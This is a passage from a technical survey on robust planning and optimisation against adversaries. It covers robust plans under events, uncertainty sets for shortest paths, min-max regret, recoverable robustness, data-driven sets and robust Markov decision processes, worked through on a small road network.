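A defender can generate a plan with an ordinary planner that ignores events, then check whether events could invalidate it. If the plan fails the check, the defender needs another, and nothing makes the next one more likely to pass. Chrpa and Karpas therefore built the fast check into the search. Their planner adds an action to a partial plan only if the action passes the check at that point. It also discards a partial plan if events could have changed something the goal requires and no action can restore it.

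An action can restore a variable to a known value only if it works whatever the variable's current value is. For example, an action that closes a hatch whether it was open or shut guarantees that the hatch is shut. If the action required the hatch to be open, the plan couldn't include it once an event might have shut the hatch.

Chrpa and Karpas tested both approaches on three domains, using Lama as the ordinary planner. Each domain had six tasks, all of which had a robust plan. In the second domain, the vehicle can dive under the ships where the water is deep. In the third, two-handed robots deliver objects between rooms, and a fragile object can break if the robot carrying it has something in its other hand or meets another robot in the corridor.

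| Domain | Lama's plans that were robust | Longest time to plan and check | Time to generate a robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and ships | 5 of 6 | 0.29 s | 0.05–862.82 s |
| Vehicle that can dive | 1 of 6 | 0.28 s | 0.04–15.90 s |
| Service robots | 2 of 6 | 0.18 s | 0.03–57.98 s |

The exact check and the fast check agreed on all 18 plans, and the fast check generally took a third to half as long. These cases were easy for the exact check because the planner could quickly detect that the goal of each unsolvable invalidating task was unreachable.

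Lama did well in the first domain mainly because the ships' corridors ran down the middle of the grid and each of the two vehicles usually collected the samples on its own side. In the second domain, nothing in Lama's task favored making the vehicle dive. Generating robust plans took much longer, even though the largest grid in the first domain had only 36 cells. The search used no heuristic, and its slowest run came close to the 900-second limit.

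In the ten tasks where Lama's plan failed the check, the robust plan was two or four actions longer. Lama is a satisficing planner and may have missed shorter plans, so robustness could require more extra actions in these tasks than this difference shows, but not fewer.

The time needed could be far worse in general. Chrpa and Karpas proved that a shortest robust plan never has more actions than there are sets of states. If the set of possible states at one point in a plan contains the set from an earlier point, whatever works from the later set also works from the earlier one, so the actions in between can be removed. A task with only 20 true-or-false facts has about a million states, and the number of sets of those states has more than 315,000 digits. From this bound, they concluded that a doubly exponential amount of memory is enough to decide whether a robust plan exists.

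*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) suggests that a tighter bound is possible. It cites proofs that a closely related problem, planning without observations, is EXPSPACE-complete, so it needs only exponential memory. Exponential memory should also be enough here, because an algorithm can guess the actions one at a time and store only the current set of possible states.

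### Complete and optimal methods

The 2024 planner can miss a robust plan for the same reason that the fast check can reject one. Chrpa and Karpas's *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (2026) presents two methods that find a robust plan whenever one exists and otherwise report that none exists.

Both methods track which variables are "affected", meaning that events could have given them more than one possible value by that point in the plan. A plan that works without events is robust if and only if no action's preconditions include a variable that is affected when the action is executed, and the goal includes no variable that is affected at the end. The planner can therefore store the state that would result without events and a list of affected variables, instead of all the possible states.

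The first method, COMP, checks whether a variable is affected by solving a planning task much like the invalidating task. The events and the actions chosen so far are available, and the goal is to give the variable a different value from the one it would have without events. Each of these tasks is PSPACE-complete, and a search can involve thousands of them. COMP skips many of them because a new action can't make more variables affected unless it creates a condition that some event needs. If it doesn't create one, COMP only has to recheck the variables that the action has just reset.

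The second method, ECOMP, first makes two quick estimates. One ignores deletions, as in the fast check, and identifies variables that are certainly not affected. The other finds events that can certainly occur, and so identifies variables that certainly are affected. ECOMP then solves a planning task only for the remaining variables. When the ship has fuel for two moves, the second estimate shows that it can reach the top three cells of its corridor. The first estimate can't rule out the bottom two, so ECOMP solves a planning task for those cells and finds that they are safe.

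Either method returns a minimum-cost robust plan if it uses A* with an admissible heuristic. Chrpa and Karpas use *h*max, a standard heuristic that ignores actions' delete effects and, when several facts are needed, counts only the one with the highest estimated cost. Before computing it, they set every affected variable to "undefined", a value that satisfies no precondition. A robust plan can't rely on an affected variable until some action resets it, so any robust way to complete the plan also solves this modified task. The estimate therefore never exceeds the true remaining cost.

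The tests used the three earlier domains and two new ones, again with six tasks each. In one new domain, the ships have limited fuel. In the other, an agent must cross a grid without being bitten by dogs on fixed-length leashes. The tests also included a set of vehicle tasks with no robust plan. The table gives the time in seconds for the last task in each set, with A* and *h*max.

| Domain | 2024 method | COMP | ECOMP |
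|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and ships | 649.74 | 133.78 | 154.66 |
| Vehicle and ships, no robust plan | 0.05 | 1.23 | 0.27 |
| Vehicle that can dive | 5.92 | 424.93 | 2.86 |
| Service robots | 9.08 | 805.17 | 5.21 |
| Ships with limited fuel | wrongly found no plan | 454.95 | 96.90 |
| Dogs on leashes | wrongly found no plan | 177.25 | 186.68 |

The 2024 method classified all 12 tasks in the two new domains as having no robust plan, but nine of them had one. COMP and ECOMP gave the right answer every time. ECOMP was also faster than the older method on most of the harder tasks in the original domains, because the rule about new actions let it skip many checks. On the last service robot task, COMP had to solve more than 30,000 extra planning tasks, while ECOMP settled every case with the two estimates. The heuristic helped less, and on the last task in the first domain ECOMP was slightly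 slower with it than with plain breadth-first search.

### Tasks without a robust plan

Most of the test tasks were chosen to have robust plans, but many tasks have none. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) warned in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* that robust plans might exist only in a very restricted number of cases, and are likely only if they are short. This is because the ships could be in more places after each action.

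How often a robust plan exists also depends on how fast events can occur. In the 2020 model, a ship can move only one cell for each action of the vehicle. In one example, the vehicle needs five steps to cross a ship's path and the ship needs eight to interfere, so the crossing is safe. Under the 2024 definition, the ship could make all eight moves before the vehicle makes one, so the same crossing is not robust. Chrpa and Karpas took this stricter assumption from *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017), which studies rules that stop agents from interfering with one another. Their model has no clock, so it can't rule out events happening much faster than actions. A defender who knows the adversary's top speed can assume a limit, as the 2020 model does, and will find robust plans more often.

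Even under the weaker assumption, some tasks need a policy. Another domain in the 2020 paper, based on a computer game, has platforms that shrink in stages, disappear and later reappear. A robust plan can cross at most two platforms in a row, but a policy can cross three, because the agent can wait on the first until the other two are large enough, and step back if the first gets too small.

Chrpa and colleagues therefore used robust plans only for the dangerous parts of a journey. Their agent moves between safe states, which events alone can't turn into dead ends. At each safe state it observes its surroundings and looks for a robust plan to the next one. On 12 problems with 100 runs each, this agent always reached its goal. An agent that simply replanned when its next action was impossible succeeded in 49% to 98% of runs on the ship problems and in 1% to 24% on the platform problems. The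 events in these tests were random, and an adversary could have done more damage to the replanning agent. However, if no robust plan leads out of a safe state, the safer agent may wait there forever.

Another option is to fix the order of the actions but let the agent decide when to take each one. *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas) attaches a condition to each action, such as the ship having left the area, and the agent waits until it is met. *On Generating Robust Plans and Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2025) later built on robust plans to generate such strategies. This approach requires working sensors and a fair nature, meaning that an event that keeps getting the chance to occur eventually does. An adversary has no reason to be fair and can keep the ship in the corridor indefinitely. Waiting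 also doesn't help if a ship drops an object at a random place, because no fixed order of moves will reach it every time.

### Events missing from the model

A robust plan, unlike a K-resilient one, protects only against events included in the model. If the model doesn't include the closure of the direct road and the adversary closes that road, the driver's robust plan fails at the first step and contains no alternative.

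Defenders can't solve this by listing every event they can think of. Adding events to the list never makes a plan less safe, because a plan that is robust against a set of events is also robust against any subset of it. But a longer list can leave the planner with no robust plan. For example, if the direct road can also close, no route from S to T is robust.

When the defender is unsure what belongs in the model, measuring how robust a plan is can be more useful than only checking whether it is robust. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) considers actions that may have extra preconditions or effects. Three such uncertain details give eight possible versions of the model, and a plan's robustness is the total probability of the versions in which it succeeds. This measure leaves out details that nobody listed, and it requires probabilities that an adversary may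 be able to influence.

These models also treat the cost of each action as fixed. If the adversary can slow roads but not close them, every drive remains possible, so the route through A counts as a robust plan even though it can become slower than the direct road.

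## Choosing a plan for the worst case over a set of possible costs

Against an adversary who can only slow roads, the defender's task is to limit the cost. Robust optimisation does this by choosing the plan that costs least after the adversary has done as much harm as it can. Let *X* be the set of plans and *U* the uncertainty set, which here contains combinations of road costs. The defender solves the min-max problem

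min_{*x* ∈ *X*} max_{*c* ∈ *U*} Σ *cᵢxᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the plan uses road *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The driver commits to a route, and the adversary then picks the costs in *U* that are worst for that route. Whether a computer can solve this quickly depends mostly on the shape of *U*.

### Four uncertainty sets

The simplest set gives each road an interval from its normal cost *cᵢ* to *cᵢ* + *dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the cap on the added cost, and lets all roads reach their upper costs at once. Every route is then at its worst when all roads are at their upper costs, so one run of a shortest-path algorithm with those costs solves the problem. On the road network, it returns the direct road, at a cost of 12. *Robust Combinatorial Optimization under Convex and Discrete Cost Uncertainty* (Buchheim and Kurtz, 2017) notes that intervals often lead to very conservative choices because they allow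 every cost to be at its worst at the same time.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim made the set less pessimistic by allowing at most Γ costs to rise. With Γ = 0 the adversary can't raise any costs, and with Γ equal to the number of roads the set is the original interval set. The min-max problem stays easy to solve for every Γ, using a method described below.

A third option is a finite list of scenarios, each of which gives a cost for every road. Historical records naturally come in this form. But finding the route with the lowest worst-case cost is NP-hard even with two scenarios, because any method for doing so could also solve the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The proof uses a chain of junctions with one step per number and two parallel roads at each step. For the number 5, one road costs 5 in the first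 scenario and 0 in the second, and the other road has the reverse costs. Each route through the chain divides the numbers into two groups, and its costs in the two scenarios are the sums of those groups. The lowest worst-case cost equals half the total of the list exactly when an equal split exists.

Ordinary shortest-path algorithms keep only the lowest-cost path to each junction. With two scenarios, one path may cost less in the first and another in the second, so the algorithm has to keep both. The number of paths to keep can double at every step. For a fixed number of scenarios, some algorithms can get as close to the optimum as the user likes. Kasperski and Zieliński point out in *Robust discrete optimization under discrete and interval uncertainty* that the running times of these algorithms are exponential in the number of scenarios, which limits their practical use. For any number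 of scenarios *K*, a driver can assign each road its highest cost across the scenarios and find the shortest path using those costs. The worst-case cost of that path is at most *K* times the optimum.

Ellipsoids come from statistics. If μ contains the average costs and Σ describes how the costs vary together, the set contains all *c* with (*c* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*c* − μ) ≤ λ. The worst-case cost of a route is then

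μᵀ*x* + √(λ · *x*ᵀΣ*x*),

its average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. An ellipsoid can be so thin that it is just the line between two scenarios. The worst point on a line is one of its ends, so this case is as hard as a list of two scenarios. If the delays on different roads are uncorrelated, the variances simply add up along a route, and only the square root stands in the way of an ordinary shortest-path calculation. Approximation to any precision is possible in that case, but Buchheim and Kurtz listed the existence of a fast exact algorithm as an open problem.

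The choice of set changes the route as well as the difficulty:

| Uncertainty set | Best route | Worst cost | Complexity of robust shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | S–T | 12 | one shortest-path run |
| At most one road slowed (Γ = 1) | S–B–T | 11 | polynomial |
| Two scenarios: A–T costs 5 more, or S–B costs 2 more | S–A–B–T | 10 | NP-hard |
| Ellipsoid centred on the normal costs, with the caps as half-widths | S–B–T | 11.8 | NP-hard in general; open in 2017 if uncorrelated |

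The route S–A–B–T in the third row is not the best route in either scenario. It wins because it avoids both slow roads.

Researchers have since proposed many other sets. *Diffusion-Robust Optimization over Graphs* (2026) lists data-driven sets and distributionally robust ones, where the probabilities are uncertain. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) describes sets that link the costs of different roads, for example by limiting the difference between the delays on neighbouring roads. After a preparatory calculation that takes about as long as finding the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, the robust problem takes no longer to solve than an ordinary shortest-path problem. This is because the links lower each road's maximum delay but still let all roads reach their new maximums together, so the set behaves like intervals with lower upper ends.

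### One shortest path for each threshold

Bertsimas and Sim published their method for the Γ set in 2003. For a given route, the worst attack adds the Γ largest caps on that route. Pick any threshold θ ≥ 0. Each cap *dᵢ* is at most θ + max(*dᵢ* − θ, 0), so

(sum of the Γ largest caps on the route) ≤ Γθ + Σ max(*dᵢ* − θ, 0),

where the sum on the right runs over all roads on the route. The two sides are equal when θ is the Γ-th largest cap, or when θ is 0 if the route has fewer than Γ roads. The worst-case cost of the route is therefore the smallest value, over all θ, of

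Γθ + Σ (*cᵢ* + max(*dᵢ* − θ, 0)).

For a fixed θ, the first term is the same for every route and the rest is a sum of road costs, so one shortest-path run with the adjusted costs *cᵢ* + max(*dᵢ* − θ, 0) finds the best route. Only 0 and the caps *dᵢ* need to be tried as values of θ, so *n* roads require at most *n* + 1 runs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Robust Optimization* derives the same formula from linear programming duality, where θ is the dual variable for the adversary's budget constraint.

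The caps on the road network are 5, 2, 1 and 0. These are the runs for Γ = 1:

| θ | S–A | A–T | S–B | B–T | Shortest route | Adjusted cost | Adjusted cost + θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | S–A–T | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | S–B–T | 9 | **11** |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | S–B–T or S–A–B–T | 11 | 12 |
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 | S–T | 12 | 12 |

The roads A–B and S–T keep their costs of 2 and 12 throughout. The lowest total is 11, so the driver should go through B, where the adversary can add at most 2 to a normal cost of 9. The adjusted costs don't depend on Γ, so the same four runs can be reused for other budgets. For Γ = 2 the totals are 18, 13, 13 and 12, so the driver should take the direct road.

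Buchheim and Kurtz cite a later proof that ⌈(*n* − Γ)/2⌉ + 1 runs are enough, which reduces the number from 1,309 to 645 for 1,308 roads and Γ = 20. Although there are more than 10⁴³ ways to choose 20 of 1,308 roads, the Γ set is easy to handle because the delays on different roads affect each other only through the limit on how many roads can be delayed. An arbitrary list of scenarios is hard to handle even if it contains only two.

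If the budget limits the total added cost, as in the attacks that Miller and colleagues study, two shortest-path runs are enough. With a total budget of *B*, the adversary adds the smaller of *B* and the sum of the route's caps. The lowest worst-case cost is therefore the smaller of two numbers: the lowest normal cost plus *B*, and the lowest cost with every road at its upper end. On the road network, a budget of 3 gives min(8 + 3, 12) = 11, and the driver can stay on the route through A.

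Attacks limited by a budget can be much harder to defend against when some use up more of the budget than others. *Robust Combinatorial Optimization Problems Under Budgeted Interdiction Uncertainty* (Goerigk and Khosravi, 2023) studies this case for problems whose constraint or objective depends on a number of items. Finding the worst attack on a given solution takes linear time, but choosing the best solution becomes NP-hard, and hard even to approximate.

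### The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the extra cost that the defender pays when no attack comes.

| Γ | Chosen route | Cost without an attack | Price of robustness | Worst cost | Worst cost of S–A–T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S–A–T | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | S–B–T | 9 | 1 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | S–T | 12 | 4 | 12 | 14 |

Protecting against one slow road adds 1 to the route's cost when there is no attack and lowers the worst case by 2. Protecting against two slow roads adds 4 and also lowers the worst case by 2, so it is worthwhile only if attacks are likely or the driver has a firm limit.

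In larger problems too, a small amount of protection can raise the normal cost only slightly. MIT OpenCourseWare gives results for choosing 100 of 200 items at the lowest total cost, where each item has a 20% chance of costing more than normal. Setting Γ = 20 raised the normal cost by 1.1% and cut the standard deviation of the actual cost by 5.8%. Setting Γ = 40 raised the normal cost by 9.1% and cut the standard deviation by 20.9%. Full protection raised the normal cost by 20.4% and cut the standard deviation by 32.1%.

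The same lecture shows how to choose Γ when uncertainty affects a constraint, such as a weight limit. With 200 uncertain coefficients, a Γ of about 34 keeps the chance of violating the constraint below 1%. This assumes the errors are independent and as likely to be favourable as unfavourable. An adversary picks the errors that do the most harm, so a defender can't choose Γ this way and has to estimate how many costs the adversary can change.

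### Minimising regret instead of cost

A defender may care less about cost than about regret. Min-max regret chooses the plan that minimises

max_{*c* ∈ *U*} (cost of the plan under *c* − cost of the best plan under *c*).

If each road's cost can vary within an interval, a route's regret is highest when the roads on it are at the upper ends of their intervals and all other roads are at their normal costs.

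| Route | Worst cost | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| S–A–T | 14 | 5 |
| S–B–T | 13 | 5 |
| S–A–B–T | 13 | 4 |
| S–B–A–T | 18 | 8 |
| S–T | 12 | 4 |

The direct road and S–A–B–T tie on regret. Regret on the direct road is highest when the adversary does nothing, because the route through A would have cost only 8. Regret on S–A–B–T is highest when the adversary slows that route. Despite the tie, only the direct road is safe for a driver with fuel for a cost of 12. Kasperski and Zieliński give an example of two paths that have the same maximum regret, but one has twice the maximum cost of the other. In another of their examples, deleting a road that no regret-minimising driver would use changes which route has the lowest regret. Regret suits a defender whom others will judge against the best available alternative, while worst-case cost is better for one with a deadline or limited fuel.

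Minimising regret is also much harder. With interval costs, a single shortest-path run solves the min-max cost problem, but the regret problem is NP-hard. The best alternative depends on the chosen route, because any road the two share is at its upper end for both. A route's regret is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from its roads.

A version of the earlier chain turns this into a proof. Given whole numbers with sum *M*, the chain has one step for each number *a*, with two parallel roads. One road always costs 2*a*, and the other costs anything from 0 to 3*a*. A bypass from the start of the chain to its end costs between *M* and 10*M*. The bypass is a bad choice because its regret can reach 10*M*, but at its lowest cost it can be the best alternative to a route through the chain.

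Let *P* be the sum of the numbers for which the driver takes the uncertain road. In the worst case, the driver's route costs 2*M* + *P*. The best alternative costs 2*P* along the chain or *M* on the bypass, whichever is less. The maximum regret is therefore the larger of 2*M* − *P* and *M* + *P*. It falls to 3*M*/2 only if *P* = *M*/2, which requires some of the numbers to add up to exactly half the total. A fast algorithm for minimising regret would therefore solve the partition problem.

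The minimum regret is easy to approximate. Kasperski and Zieliński cite a proof that when every road's cost is set to the midpoint of its interval, the shortest path has a maximum regret of at most twice the optimum. On the road network, the routes through A and B tie at a midpoint cost of 11, and each has a maximum regret of 5, compared with the optimum of 4. For ellipsoids, *Min-Max Regret Problems with Ellipsoidal Uncertainty Sets* (Chassein and Goerigk, 2016) develops a method that starts from a simplified problem and adds constraints as needed.

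Choosing the route at random makes the regret problem easier to solve. If the adversary knows the probabilities but not which route is drawn, an algorithm can find the probabilities that minimize the maximum expected regret in polynomial time, both for intervals and for lists of scenarios. On the road network, tossing a coin between the routes through A and B already reduces the maximum expected regret to 2.5, while no fixed route gets it below 4. As with random strategies for the Canadian traveller, the advantage disappears if the adversary can wait to see which route the driver takes.

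### Changing the plan once the costs are known

A driver who hears about delays before leaving S doesn't have to settle on a complete route in advance. Two-stage robust optimisation covers such cases by adding a third step:

min_{*x*} max_{*c* ∈ *U*} min_{*y*} (total cost of *x* and *y* under *c*).

The defender first makes the decisions *x*, then the adversary picks the costs, and the defender sees them before making the remaining decisions *y*. If the driver can choose the whole route after seeing the costs, the worst-case cost is 9 when the adversary can slow one road and 11 when it can slow two, compared with 11 and 12 for the best fixed routes.

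The driver can get the same worst cases of 9 and 11 by preparing only the routes through A and B and taking the better one. However, *Min-Max-Min Robustness for Combinatorial Problems with Discrete Budgeted Uncertainty* (2019) proves that choosing which routes to prepare is NP-hard for shortest paths with a Γ set, although choosing a single route is easy.

In recoverable robust optimisation, the defender chooses a complete plan first and can later change only a limited part of it. Suppose the driver must register a route in advance and can later use at most one road outside it. Only the route actually driven has a cost, and the adversary can slow one road.

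| Registered route | Routes still available | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| S–A–T | S–A–T, S–T | 12 |
| S–B–T | S–B–T, S–T | 11 |
| S–A–B–T | S–A–B–T, S–A–T, S–B–T, S–T | 9 |

The driver should register S–A–B–T, which is a poor route to drive but only one road away from all the good ones.

With recourse, it also matters whether the adversary can divide its budget. *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022) distinguishes discrete Γ sets, in which each cost either rises by its full cap or not at all, from continuous ones, in which several costs can rise partway as long as the fractions add up to at most Γ. The two give the same worst case for a fixed plan but can give different ones in two-stage problems. If the driver can choose any route after hearing the delays, an adversary with Γ = 1 can spend 3/7 of its budget on A–T and 4/7 on B–T, making the routes through A and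 B each cost about 10.1. An adversary that has to slow a single road by its full cap can force a cost of only 9.

These three-step problems can be far harder than min-max. Confirming that a registered route is good requires showing that every attack has an acceptable repair, and finding such a route adds another choice. For discrete Γ sets, *Computational Complexity of the Recoverable Robust Shortest Path Problem with Discrete Recourse* (2024) proves that the problem is Σ₃ᵖ-hard if the limit applies to the number of roads dropped from the old route, or to the number dropped and added together. Σ₃ᵖ is one level above Σ₂ᵖ, the class in which some Stackelberg planning problems fall. Even finding the worst attack on a given first route is hard for Π₂ᵖ, which is on the same level as Σ₂ᵖ. *On the Complexity of Recoverable Robust Optimization in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024) extends the Σ₃ᵖ result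 to a large class of other problems.

According to *Recoverable robust shortest path problem under interval budgeted uncertainty representations* (2024), no fast algorithm can guarantee a good approximation to this problem on general networks of one-way roads unless P = NP. Jackiewicz, Kasperski and Zieliński (2024), in *Computational complexity of the recoverable robust shortest path problem in acyclic digraphs*, showed that with discrete Γ sets the problem remains impossible to approximate even on networks without cycles where roads run only from one layer of nodes to the next. With continuous sets, it is still NP-hard on such networks.

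### From road maps to planning tasks

The threshold method also works well for planning tasks with state graphs too large to write down. Each threshold gives a planning task that differs from the original only in its action costs, so the defender can solve it with an ordinary optimal planner. An admissible heuristic for the normal costs stays admissible in all of these tasks, because no threshold lowers any cost below its normal value. The defender can also skip any threshold for which Γθ plus the normal optimal cost is no lower than the best total so far. On the road network with Γ = 1, the defender can skip θ = 5 once any run has found a total of 13 or less.

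If the tasks are too large for an optimal planner, a satisficing planner can supply candidate plans. When each action occurs at most once in a plan, the plan's worst-case cost is its normal cost plus the Γ largest caps among its actions. The defender then knows that plan's worst case, but not whether another plan has a better one.

Repeated actions cause a more serious problem. The derivation relies on the fact that a shortest path uses each road at most once, but a plan for delivering parcels may include the drive from A to T three times. If the adversary slows that road for the whole day, the total delay is 15, but the threshold method with Γ = 1 counts only 5 because it treats each use as a separate target. Its answer is correct if the adversary can delay Γ individual uses of actions, but too low if the adversary can slow Γ actions every time they are used. The planner can correct this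 by recording how often it has used each action and adding the delay for each repeated use, but storing these counts can greatly increase the number of states.

In theory, planning with a list of scenarios is no harder than planning with a Γ set, because ordinary planning is already PSPACE-complete and keeping a running total for each scenario takes only polynomial extra memory. In practice, Γ sets still have an advantage because existing planners can handle each threshold without modification. With a list, the search has to keep several totals for every state and can't discard a path just because another has a lower total in one scenario.

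### Sets fitted to past data

All of these methods need someone to supply the uncertainty set. Dokka and Goerigk (2017) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* that nobody observes such a set in the real world. People have a list of measurements, and the shape of the set they draw around those measurements is an assumption.

Chassein, Dokka and Goerigk (2018), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty Sets for Data-Driven Robust Shortest Path Problems*, compared several shapes for the set of possible costs, using 46 days of Chicago traffic data. Their network had 538 nodes and 1,308 one-way roads. In the main test, they built each set from three quarters of 271 weekday-morning observations, found routes between 200 random pairs of places, and tested the routes on both these observations and the rest.

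Routes based directly on the list of observations had the best balance of average and worst-case travel time on the data used to build the set, but not on the new data, which is a sign of overfitting. Ellipsoids did well on both. Ignoring correlations between roads changed the results by less than 0.005% and made ellipsoids much faster to use. The Γ sets did poorly, and Chassein and colleagues concluded that they were not an adequate choice for robust shortest paths. But the tests used ordinary traffic, in which rush hour slows many roads together. The Γ sets limit the number of slow roads, which is a poor model of rush hour but may be a good model of a saboteur with enough equipment to block two roads.

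The Γ sets in that study ran from each road's average travel time to its recorded maximum. In *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) choose the lower costs, the caps and Γ together to fit the data as closely as possible. They measure the fit with two factors, α and β. Every cost combination in the Γ set must be at most α times some weighted average of the recorded ones, and every recorded combination must be at most β times some combination in the Γ set. A plan that is optimal for the Γ set then has a worst-case cost over the recorded data of at most αβ times the optimum. In one illustration, α = 1.18 and β = 1.32, so the plan's worst case is at most 56% above the best possible.

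This lets a defender replace an NP-hard problem with an easy one, with a known maximum loss, and the same set works for any start and destination. Computing α is NP-hard in general, but faster approximate methods gave good sets for a Chicago network with 1,318 roads and up to 1,000 scenarios. In tests on artificial data, many plans were optimal even though the guarantee allowed for a loss. But the guarantee and these measurements cover only the recorded scenarios, so they don't show how the plans would perform on days that weren't recorded.

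Chassein and colleagues' held-out observations came from the same city and weeks as the rest of their data, but an adversary can cause delays that no record contains. Suppose A–T has never been more than 1 slower than normal, so the defender sets its cap to 1 instead of 5. With Γ = 1, the route through A appears to have a worst case of 9, and the driver takes it. The adversary adds 5 to A–T, and the trip takes 13. A larger Γ wouldn't have helped. With the wrong cap, the apparent worst case for the route through A never exceeds 10, while for every other route it is at least 11 once Γ is 1 or more.

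Underestimating Γ is usually less harmful than getting a cap wrong. Each additional attack within the caps adds no more to the plan's cost than the smallest attack already included in the worst case. For example, the route through B, chosen to guard against one slow road, has a total cost of at most 13 if the adversary slows two. The possible loss from a wrong cap has no such limit.

An adversary who can influence the records doesn't need to attack on the day of the trip. If a single false report raises the recorded maximum delay on B–T from 2 to 4, the worst case for the route through B rises to 13 with Γ = 1. The direct road then looks safest, and each trip takes 12 instead of 9 for as long as the report stays in the data. A defender can reduce this danger by basing the caps on what an adversary could physically do to each road, such as how long a blocked lane would hold up traffic, and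 using past measurements only for the normal costs.

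## Planning when the probabilities of outcomes may be altered

A driver who reaches a locked gate can open it with a remote control or a key. The remote costs 1 per try and works with probability 0.9. The key costs 1.2 and always works. An adversary who jams the remote's signal makes the remote less likely to work but leaves its cost at 1. An uncertainty set over road costs can't describe this attack, because it assumes that every action has its planned result.

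The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions with costs *c*(*s*, *a*), and a probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to each state. The same policy can lead to different journeys, so the usual aim is to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost of all possible journeys, weighted by their probabilities.

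### Expected cost and the Bellman equation

Let *V*(*s*) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from *s*. It is 0 at the goal, and every other state satisfies the Bellman equation

*V*(*s*) = min_{*a*} [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. If every action has only one possible outcome, the sum has a single term and the equation describes an ordinary shortest path.

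A driver at the gate who keeps using the remote incurs a cost of 1 each time, with a 10% chance of ending up back at the gate. The expected cost satisfies *V* = 1 + 0.1*V*, so *V* = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The key costs 1.20, so the remote is the better choice.

Value iteration solves the equation for larger problems. It guesses a value for every state, puts those values into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats. For the remote, a first guess of 0 leads to 1, then 1.1, then 1.11. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) notes that for many objectives at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so the planner doesn't need to remember past events or choose at random.

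### Letting an adversary choose the probabilities

A robust MDP replaces the fixed probabilities for each action with a set *U*(*s*, *a*) of allowed ones, and the adversary picks from that set. The Bellman equation gains an inner maximum:

*V*(*s*) = min_{*a*} [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + max_{*p* ∈ *U*(*s*, *a*)} Σ *p*(*s′*) *V*(*s′*) ].

Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that value iteration still works with this change, but each round must also find the worst allowed probabilities for every action.

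Suppose jamming can lower the remote's success probability from 0.9 to 0.8.

| Action | Expected cost without jamming | Expected cost with jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Key | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The robust policy is to use the key. It costs 0.09 more than the remote if nobody jams the signal and 0.05 less if somebody does. Over many gates, the remote would still have the lower average cost unless the adversary jammed more than 64% of them, so the key suits a driver who needs a bound on the expected cost at every gate. The choice also depends on how much jamming can lower the probability. If it could lower the probability only to 0.84, the remote's worst expected cost would be 1.19 and the driver should use the remote.

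### Finding the worst case by sorting

With two outcomes, the adversary simply makes the bad one as likely as possible. With more, raising one probability means lowering another, because they must add up to 1. In an interval MDP, where each outcome's probability has a lower and an upper bound, the worst case is still easy to find:

1. Sort the outcomes by their current estimates of *V*, with the most expensive first.
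2. Give every outcome its lower bound.
3. Go down the list, raising each outcome to its upper bound until the probabilities add up to 1. The last outcome raised may get only part of its increase.

No other allowed choice is worse for the planner, because each one moves probability from worse outcomes to better ones.

Suppose the driver on the road network can also leave S by an unmarked lane that costs 3 to drive. It may lead to T, to B or back to S. The best known route from S costs 8, and the best route from B costs 4.

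| Where the lane leads | Estimated remaining cost | Allowed probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| T | 0 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. S gets 0.2 and B gets the other 0.1. The expected remaining cost is 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2, so the lane has a total expected cost of 6.2. This is lower than 8, so 6.2 becomes the new estimate for S.

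The next round uses the new estimate, so the order of the outcomes can change. If value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 for S instead of 8, B is the worst outcome in the first round and receives all the spare probability, but S is the worst from the second round on. Running the calculation from both 0 and 8 gives a lower and an upper bound on the true value, which is about 5.43.

| Round | Lower bound at S | Upper bound at S |
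|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.60 | 6.20 |
| 2 | 5.18 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.35 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 5.41 | 5.45 |

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a pair of bounds like this to compute the probability of success.

Value iteration that produces only a single sequence of estimates can stop far from the true value. Suppose an action costs 0.001, succeeds with probability 0.0001, and is repeated until it succeeds. The expected total cost is 10, but the first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.001. A solver that stops when the estimates change by less than 0.01 would stop there. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* that two tools for interval models, PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, used stopping rules that didn't guarantee accuracy. This error is dangerous for a defender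 because value iteration that starts from 0 underestimates the worst-case cost.

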